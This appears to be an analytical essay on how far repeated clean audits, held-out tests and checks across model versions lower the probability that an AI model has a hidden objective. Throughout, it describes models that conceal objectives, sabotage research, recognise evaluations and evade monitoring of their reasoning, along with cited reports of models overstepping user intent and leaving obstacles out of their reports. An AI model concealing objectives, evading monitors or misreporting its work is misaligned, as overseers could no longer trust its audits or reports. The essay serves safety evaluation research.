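The game also shows how a single team can lose the benefit of several methods. In the first phase, the probes correctly pointed to deception in one of the sandbaggers. But they had also given false alarms, so the team didn't trust them enough to overrule its reading of the transcripts. Even if two methods fail separately, the team's verdict depends mostly on whichever one it believes. With only one team, Taylor and colleagues could not measure whether other teams would have made the same mistakes.

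*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* has more auditors, so it gives better evidence on overlap. A researcher carried out ten AI safety projects honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach a wrong conclusion. Twenty-five people with varying machine learning experience carried out 104 audits, each covering one version and involving 90 minutes of active work. They could use AI assistants and run experiments.

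The auditors' AUROC was 0.59, not significantly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. At a threshold of 50% confidence, they flagged 30 of 55 sabotage cases and 17 of 49 honest ones. If the same rates applied to hidden objectives, one clean verdict would lower the probability of one from 10% to only 7.2%.

The auditors also had five guesses at what was wrong. They fully identified a planted flaw in 17% of opportunities, partly identified it in 9%, and missed it in 74%. Three to six people examined each version. If every flaw had been equally hard to find and the auditors had missed them independently, we would expect about 8 of the 33 flaws to escape everyone, but 16 did. In one version, four of five auditors fully identified one major flaw and the fifth partly identified it, but all five missed two other major flaws.

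Different auditors found some different flaws. With half credit for a partial identification, one audit scored 21.9% on average, and the best answers from two audits scored 33.9%. Two independent audits would have scored about 39% if all flaws were equally hard to find. A second auditor therefore helped, but less than would be expected if the audits were independent.

People and language models that audited the same projects each found some flaws that the other missed. GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two flaws that no person had even partly identified, while people fully identified one that no model had. On major flaws, though, one person and Claude Fable 5.1 together scored 52.0%, lower than two different Fable procedures (55.9%) and higher than two people (37.9%). Adding a second attempt by a strong auditor can therefore help more than adding a more different auditor, as long as the two attempts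 don't miss all the same flaws.

The average overlap may give too much assurance against an opponent who can choose when to act. After preparing each sabotaged version, the researcher rated how easy it would be to audit. No person or model even partly identified any of the flaws in the three versions rated hardest to audit. These are only three cases from one researcher, and two of them were very similar. Still, if a model could also judge which of its actions were hard to audit and chose those, the average miss rate would understate how often auditors failed.

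### Working blind and sharing leads

Teams that don't see each other's work can't copy each other's mistakes. The organiser can also count how often they miss the same thing, which is impossible once they have discussed the case. The sabotage study also suggests that several short audits can find more than a single long one. The combined reports of three people after 30 minutes scored 39.0% on major flaws, while one person's report after 90 minutes scored 25.2%.

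That comparison assumes somebody can pick out the correct suggestions. Across the final reports on sabotaged projects, 64 of the auditors' suggestions matched a planted flaw and 195 did not. The auditors' confidence did little to distinguish the two groups, with a median of 30% for the suggestions that matched and 20% for the others. An organisation that collects reports from blind teams therefore has to investigate many false leads.

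Sharing leads doesn't remove this problem. Most of the auditors began with the same two reports by Claude Opus 4.8. The best answers from those reports would have scored about 33%, but the auditors who could read them and also run experiments averaged 21.9%. Many had a correct lead and didn't keep it. Some also abandoned their own findings. Auditors had at least partly identified 11 flaws after 30 minutes that were missing from their reports after 90. The study did not compare auditors with and without the AI reports, so we can't tell whether the shared starting point made them more likely to miss the same flaws.

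Blind teams also cannot combine clues. One team may notice that a model favours one supplier in a few conversations, and another that its answers change with the type of customer. Each observation may be too little on its own to identify the model's objective, so both teams could report a clean result.

The earlier common-cause example illustrates the trade-off. Two teams work without seeing each other's results. Each misses 40 of 100 hidden objectives, and both miss the same 25, including 20 that neither could find alone. Two clean results then leave a 2.7% probability of a hidden objective. If the second team hears about the first team's clean result before starting, and half the time accepts it without further work, both miss 32.5 on average and the probability is 3.5%. If the teams instead work blind and share leads afterwards, and the combined clues let them find half of those 20, both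 miss 15 and the probability is 1.6%.

An organiser can get most of the benefits of both independent work and collaboration by having each team submit a dated verdict and a list of unresolved leads before it sees anyone else's. The teams can then exchange leads and continue. The organiser can use the first verdicts to estimate the overlap between teams, and the later work may find something that no team could find alone. If the teams still find nothing after the exchange, that should count as one result from a larger team, because they have seen the same evidence and may have talked each other out of the same suspicion.

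## Clean audits repeated over checkpoints and model versions

A developer can also get more clean results by repeating an audit on the same model, on checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training), or on each new version. How much assurance the repeats add depends on which of these it audits and on whether the audit keeps the same blind spots.

Rerunning an audit on an unchanged model can only catch what the first run missed by chance. If the audit samples new responses and its misses are independent across runs, a second clean result lowers the probability from 4.3% to 1.7%, as a second independent method would. If the auditor applies the same probe to the same saved activations, the probability stays at 4.3%.

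A checkpoint is a slightly different model from the finished one, so a clean result halfway through training is little evidence about an objective the model acquires later. If the model already has an objective at the checkpoint and keeps it, the final audit covers it too, and the checkpoint audit adds nothing when both have the same blind spots. Early audits are most useful if an objective is visible before the model has learned to conceal it. Suppose half of the objectives in finished models are already present at a checkpoint, and an audit there misses only 10% of them, independently of what the final audit misses. The final audit still misses 40%, so the joint miss rate is 0.4 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5), or 22%. Two clean results then leave a 2.4% probability of a hidden objective.

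A new version may have acquired an objective that its predecessor lacked, so the risk can rise between audits. Earlier clean results are still relevant, but only to what the new version inherited. Further training can also make the audit more or less effective.

### When passed tests may be correlated

Engineers who assess safety-critical software often judge one unchanging system from a long run of passed tests. They usually assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, worked out what happens if the assessor isn't sure that the tests are independent.

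An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors can justify one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. Many priors are compatible with those beliefs, and the method uses whichever gives the lowest final confidence.

An example from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how the calculation works. The 5% in step 3 is an added assumption.

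1. The assessor chooses a claim to test, which is that the software fails on at most one demand in 10,000. Call this bound b.
2. From evidence about how the developers built the software, the assessor is 75% confident that it does much better and fails on at most one demand in 100,000. Call this confidence θ and the lower failure rate ε. The assessor says nothing about how the other 25% is distributed.
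3. The assessor gives a 5% probability, φ, that test outcomes are positively correlated, which means that successes and failures come in runs.
4. A simple model gives the probability of passing n tests in a row. If x is the probability of failing a test, and λ is the probability that one failure is followed by another, this is (1 − x)·[1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹. When λ = x the tests are independent and the formula becomes (1 − x)ⁿ. When λ = 1 every test repeats the result of the first, so the probability is 1 − x however many tests there are.
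5. The method then finds the worst compatible prior. In that prior, good software is only just as good as the assessor claimed, and bad software is only just bad enough to break the claim. All of the 5% doubt goes to bad software whose tests are perfectly correlated.
6. Bayes' theorem gives the assessor's confidence in the claim after n passed tests:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + φ(1 − b) + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

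The assessor can also allow for negative correlation, but Salako and Zhao found that this makes no noticeable difference when every test passes. A system whose failures alternate with successes would soon have failed a test.

| Tests passed | Confidence if tests are independent | With 5% doubt | With 5% doubt, if good software is fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 84.6% | 85.9% |
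| 36,000 | 98.7% | 90.4% | 93.1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 84.7% | 93.7% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 9.2% | 93.8% |

With the 5% doubt, confidence peaks at about 90% and then falls towards zero as more tests are passed. Software that fails once in 100,000 demands would very probably have failed at least once in 500,000 independent tests, whereas bad software with perfectly correlated tests would almost certainly have passed them all. Bad software with correlated tests therefore becomes the better explanation for the clean record. A smaller φ delays the fall but doesn't prevent it.

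The fall depends on an assumption that even good software has some small failure rate. In the last column, the assessor is instead 75% confident that the software has no faults at all. Fault-free software never becomes an unlikely explanation for a run of passes, so confidence keeps rising, but only towards a ceiling of

θ / [θ + (1 − b)φ]

which is 93.8% in this example. More tests can't separate fault-free software from bad software that would pass every test anyway.

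Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall in confidence when the assessor could justify a complete, continuous prior for the failure rate. They tried three such priors, each with an average failure rate of one in 10,000, and gave a 5% probability to positive correlation. A continuous prior gives no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, so confidence eventually falls to zero under all three. The fall came later under the priors that gave more initial confidence in the claim.

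Even a very small doubt about independence can greatly weaken the conclusion. In another of their examples, software that can't be fault-free has passed 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than about 4.7 in every 100,000 demands. If the assessor gives positive correlation a probability of just 0.35%, they can be 99% confident only that it fails on fewer than one in ten.

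A few failures can help, much as a line-up identification became more credible when one witness dissented. If a system has both passed and failed tests, its outcomes can't be perfectly correlated, so confidence can eventually approach 100%. Salako and Zhao illustrate this with the claim that a self-driving car has at most one fatal event per 100 million miles. But each failure also greatly increases how much successful testing is needed afterwards, and consecutive failures increase it more than isolated ones. If the assessor's initial confidence in the system is too low compared with the doubt about correlation, no number of further successes will help.

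### Where audits differ from software tests

A model with no hidden objective is like fault-free software. If an audit has no false alarms, such a model passes every time, so an auditor's confidence that there is no hidden objective rises towards a ceiling as clean audits accumulate. In the earlier common-cause example, 10% of models have a hidden objective and the common cause hides 20% of those, so the doubt about correlation is 2% and the ceiling is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.02), or 97.8%. The remaining 2.2% is the same risk that was left after many clean results in that example.

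Clean audits give less assurance when the auditor can't say how often a shared blind spot hides an objective. Suppose 10% of models have hidden objectives, and the auditor gives a 10% probability to the tests being correlated, without saying whether this would happen with clean models or harmful ones. In the worst case consistent with those numbers, the tests are correlated for exactly the models that have hidden objectives. Those models would all pass every audit, so the probability of a hidden objective stays at 10% however many results are clean. Salako and Zhao's formula gives this result whenever the probability of correlated tests is at least as large as the prior probability that the system is bad.

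This is a worst case, which an auditor doesn't have to treat as a best estimate, but it shows which evidence would help. Salako and Zhao advise assessors to look for other reasons why tests might pass, such as test inputs that are too easy or a test oracle (the procedure that decides whether an output is correct) that misses errors. In an audit, the corresponding reasons are prompts that don't bring out the objective and a judge that doesn't detect it. A positive control can test for both if the planted objective is similar enough to a real one.

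The fall in confidence matters more for claims about how often a model misbehaves. Few people would claim that a language model never misreports its work, so a developer is more likely to claim that it misreports less than once in 10,000 tasks. If a million tests produce no misreports, the tests may be too easy or the judge may be failing.

Audits also violate some of the assumptions behind the software calculation. It assumes that test inputs have the same distribution as inputs in real use, but auditors deliberately choose unusual prompts. The correlation model assumes that each outcome depends directly only on the one before it, but audits that share a prompt or a judge can all fail because of it, whatever their order. A model that recognises tests may also have a different failure rate in real use, which no number of tests under the same conditions would reveal.

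The calculation also assumes that the failure rate doesn't change during testing. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that their statistical model can't represent updates that remove faults or accidentally add new ones, so it applies to repeated audits of one AI model but not to audits of successive versions. They suggest that if the failure rate changes, it may be better to estimate the probability that a system will operate without failure in future. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate worst-case values for that probability, but they go back to assuming that each demand has the same, independent chance of failure.

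### A new version that is probably no worse

Safety regulators sometimes allow the record of an old system to support the case for a new one. To use a simplified approval process in the United States, a medical device manufacturer must show that its new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French law on railway safety requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as it was before. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, asked how strongly the old system's record supports the case for the new one when the assessor is confident, but not certain, that the new system is no worse.

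Suppose the old system's failure probability is known to be p, and the assessor has confidence c that the new system's is no higher. The worst expected failure probability for the new system is then

1 − c(1 − p)

If p = 0.001 and the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, the result is 0.001. If the assessor is only 90% confident, the result is about 0.101, roughly a hundred times higher, because the assessor has set no limit on how bad the new system could be in the other 10% of cases.

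Testing the new system soon rules out the most extreme failure probabilities. In one example, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system's failure probability is at most 0.001 and 90% confident that the new system is no worse. After the new system passes 10 tests, its worst expected failure probability is 0.0051, and after 1,000 it is 0.00104. It then stays close to 0.001, even after 10,000 tests, because the assessor's beliefs allow for an old system that was only just as good as claimed and a new one that is no better.

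A stronger belief about the old system can remove this limit. If the assessor also assigns a 50% probability to the old system having been fault-free, 10,000 passed tests lower the new system's worst expected failure probability to 0.000037. The old system's record helps here because it is evidence that the new system may also have no faults.

Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's full distribution of failure rates as the prior for the new system is too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, both systems have an expected failure probability of about 0.001 before testing. After the new system passes 100,000 tests, using the old distribution lowers the figure to about 0.000009, but the worst compatible prior gives 0.000026, about three times as high.

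An upgrade may have made very unreliable systems only moderately unreliable and left the reliable ones unchanged. The unreliable systems then pass more tests, so a run of passes is weaker evidence that a system is reliable, even though no system has become worse.

The same thing could happen with hidden objectives. In the earlier example, an audit missed 10% of easy objectives and 70% of hard ones, and half of all objectives were easy. Suppose a new round of training makes the easy objectives act less often, so that they do less harm but become as hard to find as the others. With a 10% prior, the probability of a hidden objective after a clean audit rises from 4.3% for the old version to 7.2% for the new one, although no model has become more harmful.

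A high value for c is also hard to justify. A software bug fix is more likely to improve the program than to make it worse, so Littlewood and colleagues suggest that 50% might be a conservative choice. But a more reliable component can still make the whole system less reliable if the component's specification is wrong for that system.

Moving an unchanged system to a new setting carries a similar risk. The Ariane V rocket used part of the guidance equipment from Ariane IV, and the assumption that conditions on the new rocket would be no more demanding was wrong. A developer would make the same kind of assumption if it gave an audited model new tools or longer tasks and kept relying on the old audit. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extended the conservative method to more general claims of improvement.

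To apply this to hidden objectives, suppose an old model has a 4.3% chance of having one after a clean audit, and there is a 95% chance that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, the new version's risk before its own audit is 4.3% + 5%, or 9.3%. If its audit misses 40% of hidden objectives, regardless of what the first audit missed, a clean result lowers the risk to 3.9%. But if the audit always misses an inherited objective that the first audit missed, and 40% of new ones, a clean result lowers the risk only to 6.4%, which is still higher than the old model's risk after one clean audit.

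### Ten clean versions

Over many versions, these small increases can add up. Suppose the prior probability that a developer's first model has a hidden objective is 0% instead of the usual 10%. If a version has no hidden objective, the next update has a 5% chance of adding one, which all later versions inherit. The developer audits each version once, and every result is clean.

If the probability was p after the last audit, the update raises it to r = p + 0.05(1 − p). A clean audit with miss rate m then lowers it to

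m·r / (m·r + 1 − r)

With m = 0.4 and misses that are independent across audits, the probability is 2.1% after the first version and 2.9% after the second, and it settles near 3.5%. After that, each update raises it to about 8.3%, and the next clean audit lowers it to about 3.5% again. An objective that one audit misses will probably be found within the next few versions, so most of the remaining risk comes from recent updates.

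Now suppose the audits find 60% of hidden objectives every time and never find the other 40%. The chance that all ten versions are free of hidden objectives is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%. The chance that one appeared and the audits can't detect it is 40% of the remaining 40.1%, or 16.0%. All ten audits come back clean only in these two cases, so after ten clean results the probability of a hidden objective is 16.0/(16.0 + 59.9), or about 21%.

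The table also has a mixed case, in which 20% of objectives are undetectable and each audit has an independent 25% chance of missing any of the others. The miss rate for a newly acquired objective is 40% in all three cases with audits.

| Clean versions in a row | No audits | All misses fresh | Half of misses persist | All misses persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.1% |
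| 5 | 22.6% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 3.5% | 12.9% | 21.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 3.5% | 27.1% | 41.7% |

(In the column without audits, "clean" means only that nobody has found anything.)

If all misses persist, the developer would have the same 21% risk after auditing only the tenth version, because the last audit could find any objective that an earlier audit could have found. The earlier audits are still useful because they can catch an objective before the developer releases several models that have it.

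Adding one audit that misses different objectives would lower the risk more than repeating the old one. Suppose the developer uses a second method on the tenth version, and it misses 40% of the objectives that the first method can't detect and raises no false alarms. A clean result would lower the risk from 21% to 9.7%. The developer doesn't need to use the second method on the nine earlier versions, because every objective in this example persists into later versions.

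Ten clean versions are only weak evidence that a developer's updates introduce objectives less than 5% of the time. At a rate of 5% per update, the developer would still see ten clean results about 76% of the time if all misses persist, and about 62% of the time if they are fresh.

The result also depends on how long objectives last. If the developer trains each version from scratch and objectives don't carry over, each clean release has a 2.1% risk of a hidden objective, regardless of earlier releases. The risk no longer builds up in the latest version, but auditors get only one chance to detect each objective. The probability that at least one of ten clean releases had a hidden objective is about 19%, compared with 3.5% when objectives lasted and the audit of every later version gave a fresh chance to detect them.

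### Retraining after a failed audit

The cases so far involve only clean audits, but a developer that finds a hidden objective will usually act on it and audit again. The meaning of the final clean result depends on what the developer did between the audits.

Suppose a developer discards any model that fails and trains a new one from scratch, and each new model independently has a 10% chance of a hidden objective. A model that passes has the usual 4.3% chance of having one, whether it was the first attempt or the twentieth, because the failed models had no influence on it.

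*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses the same reasoning to defend this kind of selection. In its example, only 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If a developer tries ideas at random until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned, the same probability Bayes' theorem gives for a single pass.

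Commenters on the post objected that training ideas may succeed or fail together, since alignment may be easy enough for many of them to work or so hard that almost none do. If so, a failed audit also makes a hidden objective more likely in the next model. Suppose 80% of training methods give 5% of models a hidden objective and the other 20% give 30% of models one, which averages to the usual 10%. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 4.3% chance of a hidden objective. If the first model fails and a second from the same method passes, the second has a 9.1% chance. If the first two fail and a third passes, the third has a 13.2% chance.

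Someone who reads only the final report can't tell these cases apart. A developer should therefore disclose how many models failed before the one that passed, and how much the developer changed the training method between attempts.

### Repairing a model that failed

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers will often want to repair the one they have. Unlike retraining, a repair may remove the signs that the audit detected and leave the objective in place.

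Suppose 10 of every 100 models have a hidden objective, and the audit catches 6 of them and misses 4. The developer repairs those 6 and they pass the next audit, so all 100 models have now passed. If a share s of the repairs only made the objective undetectable, 4 + 6s of the 100 models still have hidden objectives.

| Share of repairs that only hide the objective | Probability of a hidden objective in a model that passes |
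|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% |
| 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 7.0% |
| 100% | 10% |

Repair does as well as fresh retraining only if about 96% of repairs actually remove the problem. If none do, the developer is back at the 10% it started with and no longer knows which six models had the problem.

These figures are averages over all models that pass, including those that never failed. For a repaired model that passes, the probability of a hidden objective is s, the share of false cures. At s = 20%, this is well above the 4.3% for a model that passed without repair, so it matters a good deal whether an audit report mentions the repair.

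A developer can also get a false pass without making the objective harder to detect. Suppose it tries ten different repairs on one model, auditing after each, and none has an effect. If each audit independently has a 40% chance of missing the objective, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one repair will appear to work. The developer can reduce this error by auditing the chosen repair several more times, but only if the later misses are also independent.

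The most direct way to produce false cures is to train against the audit by penalizing the model whenever it fails. The Alignment Forum post assumes that every misaligned model that fails the test has weights close to those of a misaligned model that passes. Training would then probably find that nearby model instead of an aligned one further away, and the chance of alignment would stay near the original 10%. The post acknowledges that this isn't a mathematical result, since it depends on the path training takes.

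It compares this with looking for someone who speaks French. If you ask passers-by to translate a particular sentence, anyone who manages it probably speaks French. But if you put up a poster offering a million pounds for translating that sentence, people who don't speak French will look up the answer.

The post concludes that using a detector for training is "doomed" and that using one for validation is a good idea. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply, questions such a sharp distinction because ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of alignment. Some of these measures are more useful in training and others are more useful held back for validation, and the choice also affects how often the developer will have to retrain. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* takes a more favourable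 view, suggesting that researchers could find ways to prevent or remove misalignment by iterating, or even training, against detectors, and that this would be more useful with more robust detectors.

The disagreement is partly about s. If a model can pass the detector only by losing the objective, s is close to zero, and training against the detector is a reasonable repair. If the detector responds to some surface sign of the objective, s could be close to 1. The developer can't find out which is true by rerunning the same detector, because every repaired model passes either way.

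Selecting models that pass can still leave alignment unlikely. The post notes that if 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the probability of alignment to only about 2%. The post also acknowledges that real validation is less random than its example, because developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. The more closely they follow those scores, the more a pass may reflect what they have learned about the test.

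### Audits that nobody has optimised for

A developer can check its repairs with an audit that played no part in choosing or training them. Suppose half of the repairs in the earlier example concealed the hidden objective instead of removing it. Then 7 of 100 models still have one: four that the original audit missed and three that the repairs concealed. If the developer reruns the original audit, all seven pass and the risk stays at 7%. If it uses a held-out audit that has a 40% chance of missing each of the seven, independently of the original audit, a clean result lowers the risk to 2.9%. Holding the audit out prevents misses caused by fitting the repairs to it, but it may still share the original audit's blind spots. If it misses all four objectives that the original audit missed, and 40% of the three that were concealed, a clean result lowers the risk only to 5.3%.

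Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, ran an experiment with several levels of held-out tests. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each fault, the agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks, but not the test examples. The researchers also hid one benchmark from the agents entirely.

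On all ten faults, the method with the best visible scores also did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. For some further tests, the researchers chose whichever of the leading methods had the highest hidden score. They recognised that this turned the hidden benchmark into validation data. For their final test they used Petri, the auditing program from the AuditBench experiments, because they had not used its results to select anything. Petri simulates adversarial scenarios in open-ended conversations with the model. The chosen methods reduced the fault in almost every comparison under Petri, and also did so on larger models.

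When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. This suggests that an auditor should worry more about a repair that targeted one test than about a repair that had to satisfy several different tests.

The highest visible scores also need some discounting. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents' best method is the best of about 150, so some of its lead over human proposals comes from luck. The results are also limited in how far they apply to hidden objectives, because public benchmarks already measure the faults and nobody had trained the models to conceal them. An automated researcher could not have used a visible score to improve a model whose objective never affected that score.

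An audit also stops being held out when a developer acts on its result. If it finds a problem and the developer adjusts training until the problem disappears, the model then passes a test that influenced its training. The test can still detect the same problem if it returns, but the developer needs a different test to check whether the repair worked more generally. Researchers could estimate how quickly an audit loses its value as a held-out test by training model organisms to pass one audit method and measuring how much harder the behaviour becomes for other methods to find.

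### What developers do from one generation to the next

OpenAI's recent models show why a developer can't assume that a new version is no worse than the last. The GPT-5.6 system card reports that the model had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the next flagship as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and particularly better at staying within its authorised scope. The system card for the following generation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the two GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

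These changes show that a model can improve on some alignment measures and become worse on others, so a claim that it is "no worse" needs a separate argument for each kind of behaviour. None of the changes is evidence of a hidden objective.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran regression tests with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds and had its latest automated attackers search for new ones. Old jailbreaks help show whether a problem has returned. But if the developer has trained the model to resist them, a pass is much weaker evidence about untried attacks.

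OpenAI introduced a new set of alignment evaluations for GPT-6 Astra. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company revised the card to clarify which evaluations it had built after training. Training could not have used those directly, which makes them closer to a held-out audit. The company also warned in the revision that finding no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

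In a December 2026 post about measuring alignment, OpenAI acknowledged that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be good enough for the next. One reason is that a test environment that seemed realistic to one model may be easy for its successor to recognise as artificial. The GPT-6.2 system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

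For this reason, thezvi argues that similar scores on the alignment tests mean OpenAI is losing ground. That would follow if the tests had become less sensitive. Suppose the miss rate of a reused audit rises from 40% to 60% because the new model recognises more of it. A clean result would then leave a 6.3% probability of a hidden objective instead of 4.3%, even though the result would look the same as before.

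A gradual loss of sensitivity can undo most of the benefit of repetition. If the miss rate in the ten-version example rises by five percentage points with each version, from 40% to 85%, the final risk is 14.4% even with fresh misses, compared with 3.5% when the miss rate stays at 40%.

There is some evidence that old tests are still informative. OpenAI studied models that often engage in metagaming, which is reasoning about how a test will grade or reward them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might have expected the reverse. Models that did better on the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they gave the wrong rates of misbehaviour. However, whether a model respects warnings is fairly visible, and a test that ranks models correctly on this could still miss a hidden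 objective in all of them.

OpenAI combines fixed tests of this kind with monitoring of real use and with auditor agents that change tasks and environments to bring out misbehaviour. It also has different models continue real conversations from the same points, which makes the models easier to compare. During reinforcement learning, it tracks signs of misalignment across training steps and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run.

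When the auditor agents find a problem that OpenAI's fixed tests missed, OpenAI builds a new fixed test for it. This is a sensible way to keep a known problem from returning, but the discoveries gradually become targets that developers can train against. The auditor agents will give more independent evidence about the next model if they also search in new ways, without starting from the list of problems already found.

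The UK AI Security Institute has seen changes in the same direction in its own pre-release testing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to catch an AI agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A risk rating such as the "very low" that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 therefore doesn't automatically apply to its successors. Before reusing an old audit, a developer can plant a known objective in a copy of the new model and check whether the audit still finds it. If the audit found 18 of 30 planted objectives in the old version but only 9 of 30 in the new one, its estimated miss rate would have risen from 40% to 70%. With a 10% prior probability of a hidden objective, a clean result would then leave a 7.2% probability.
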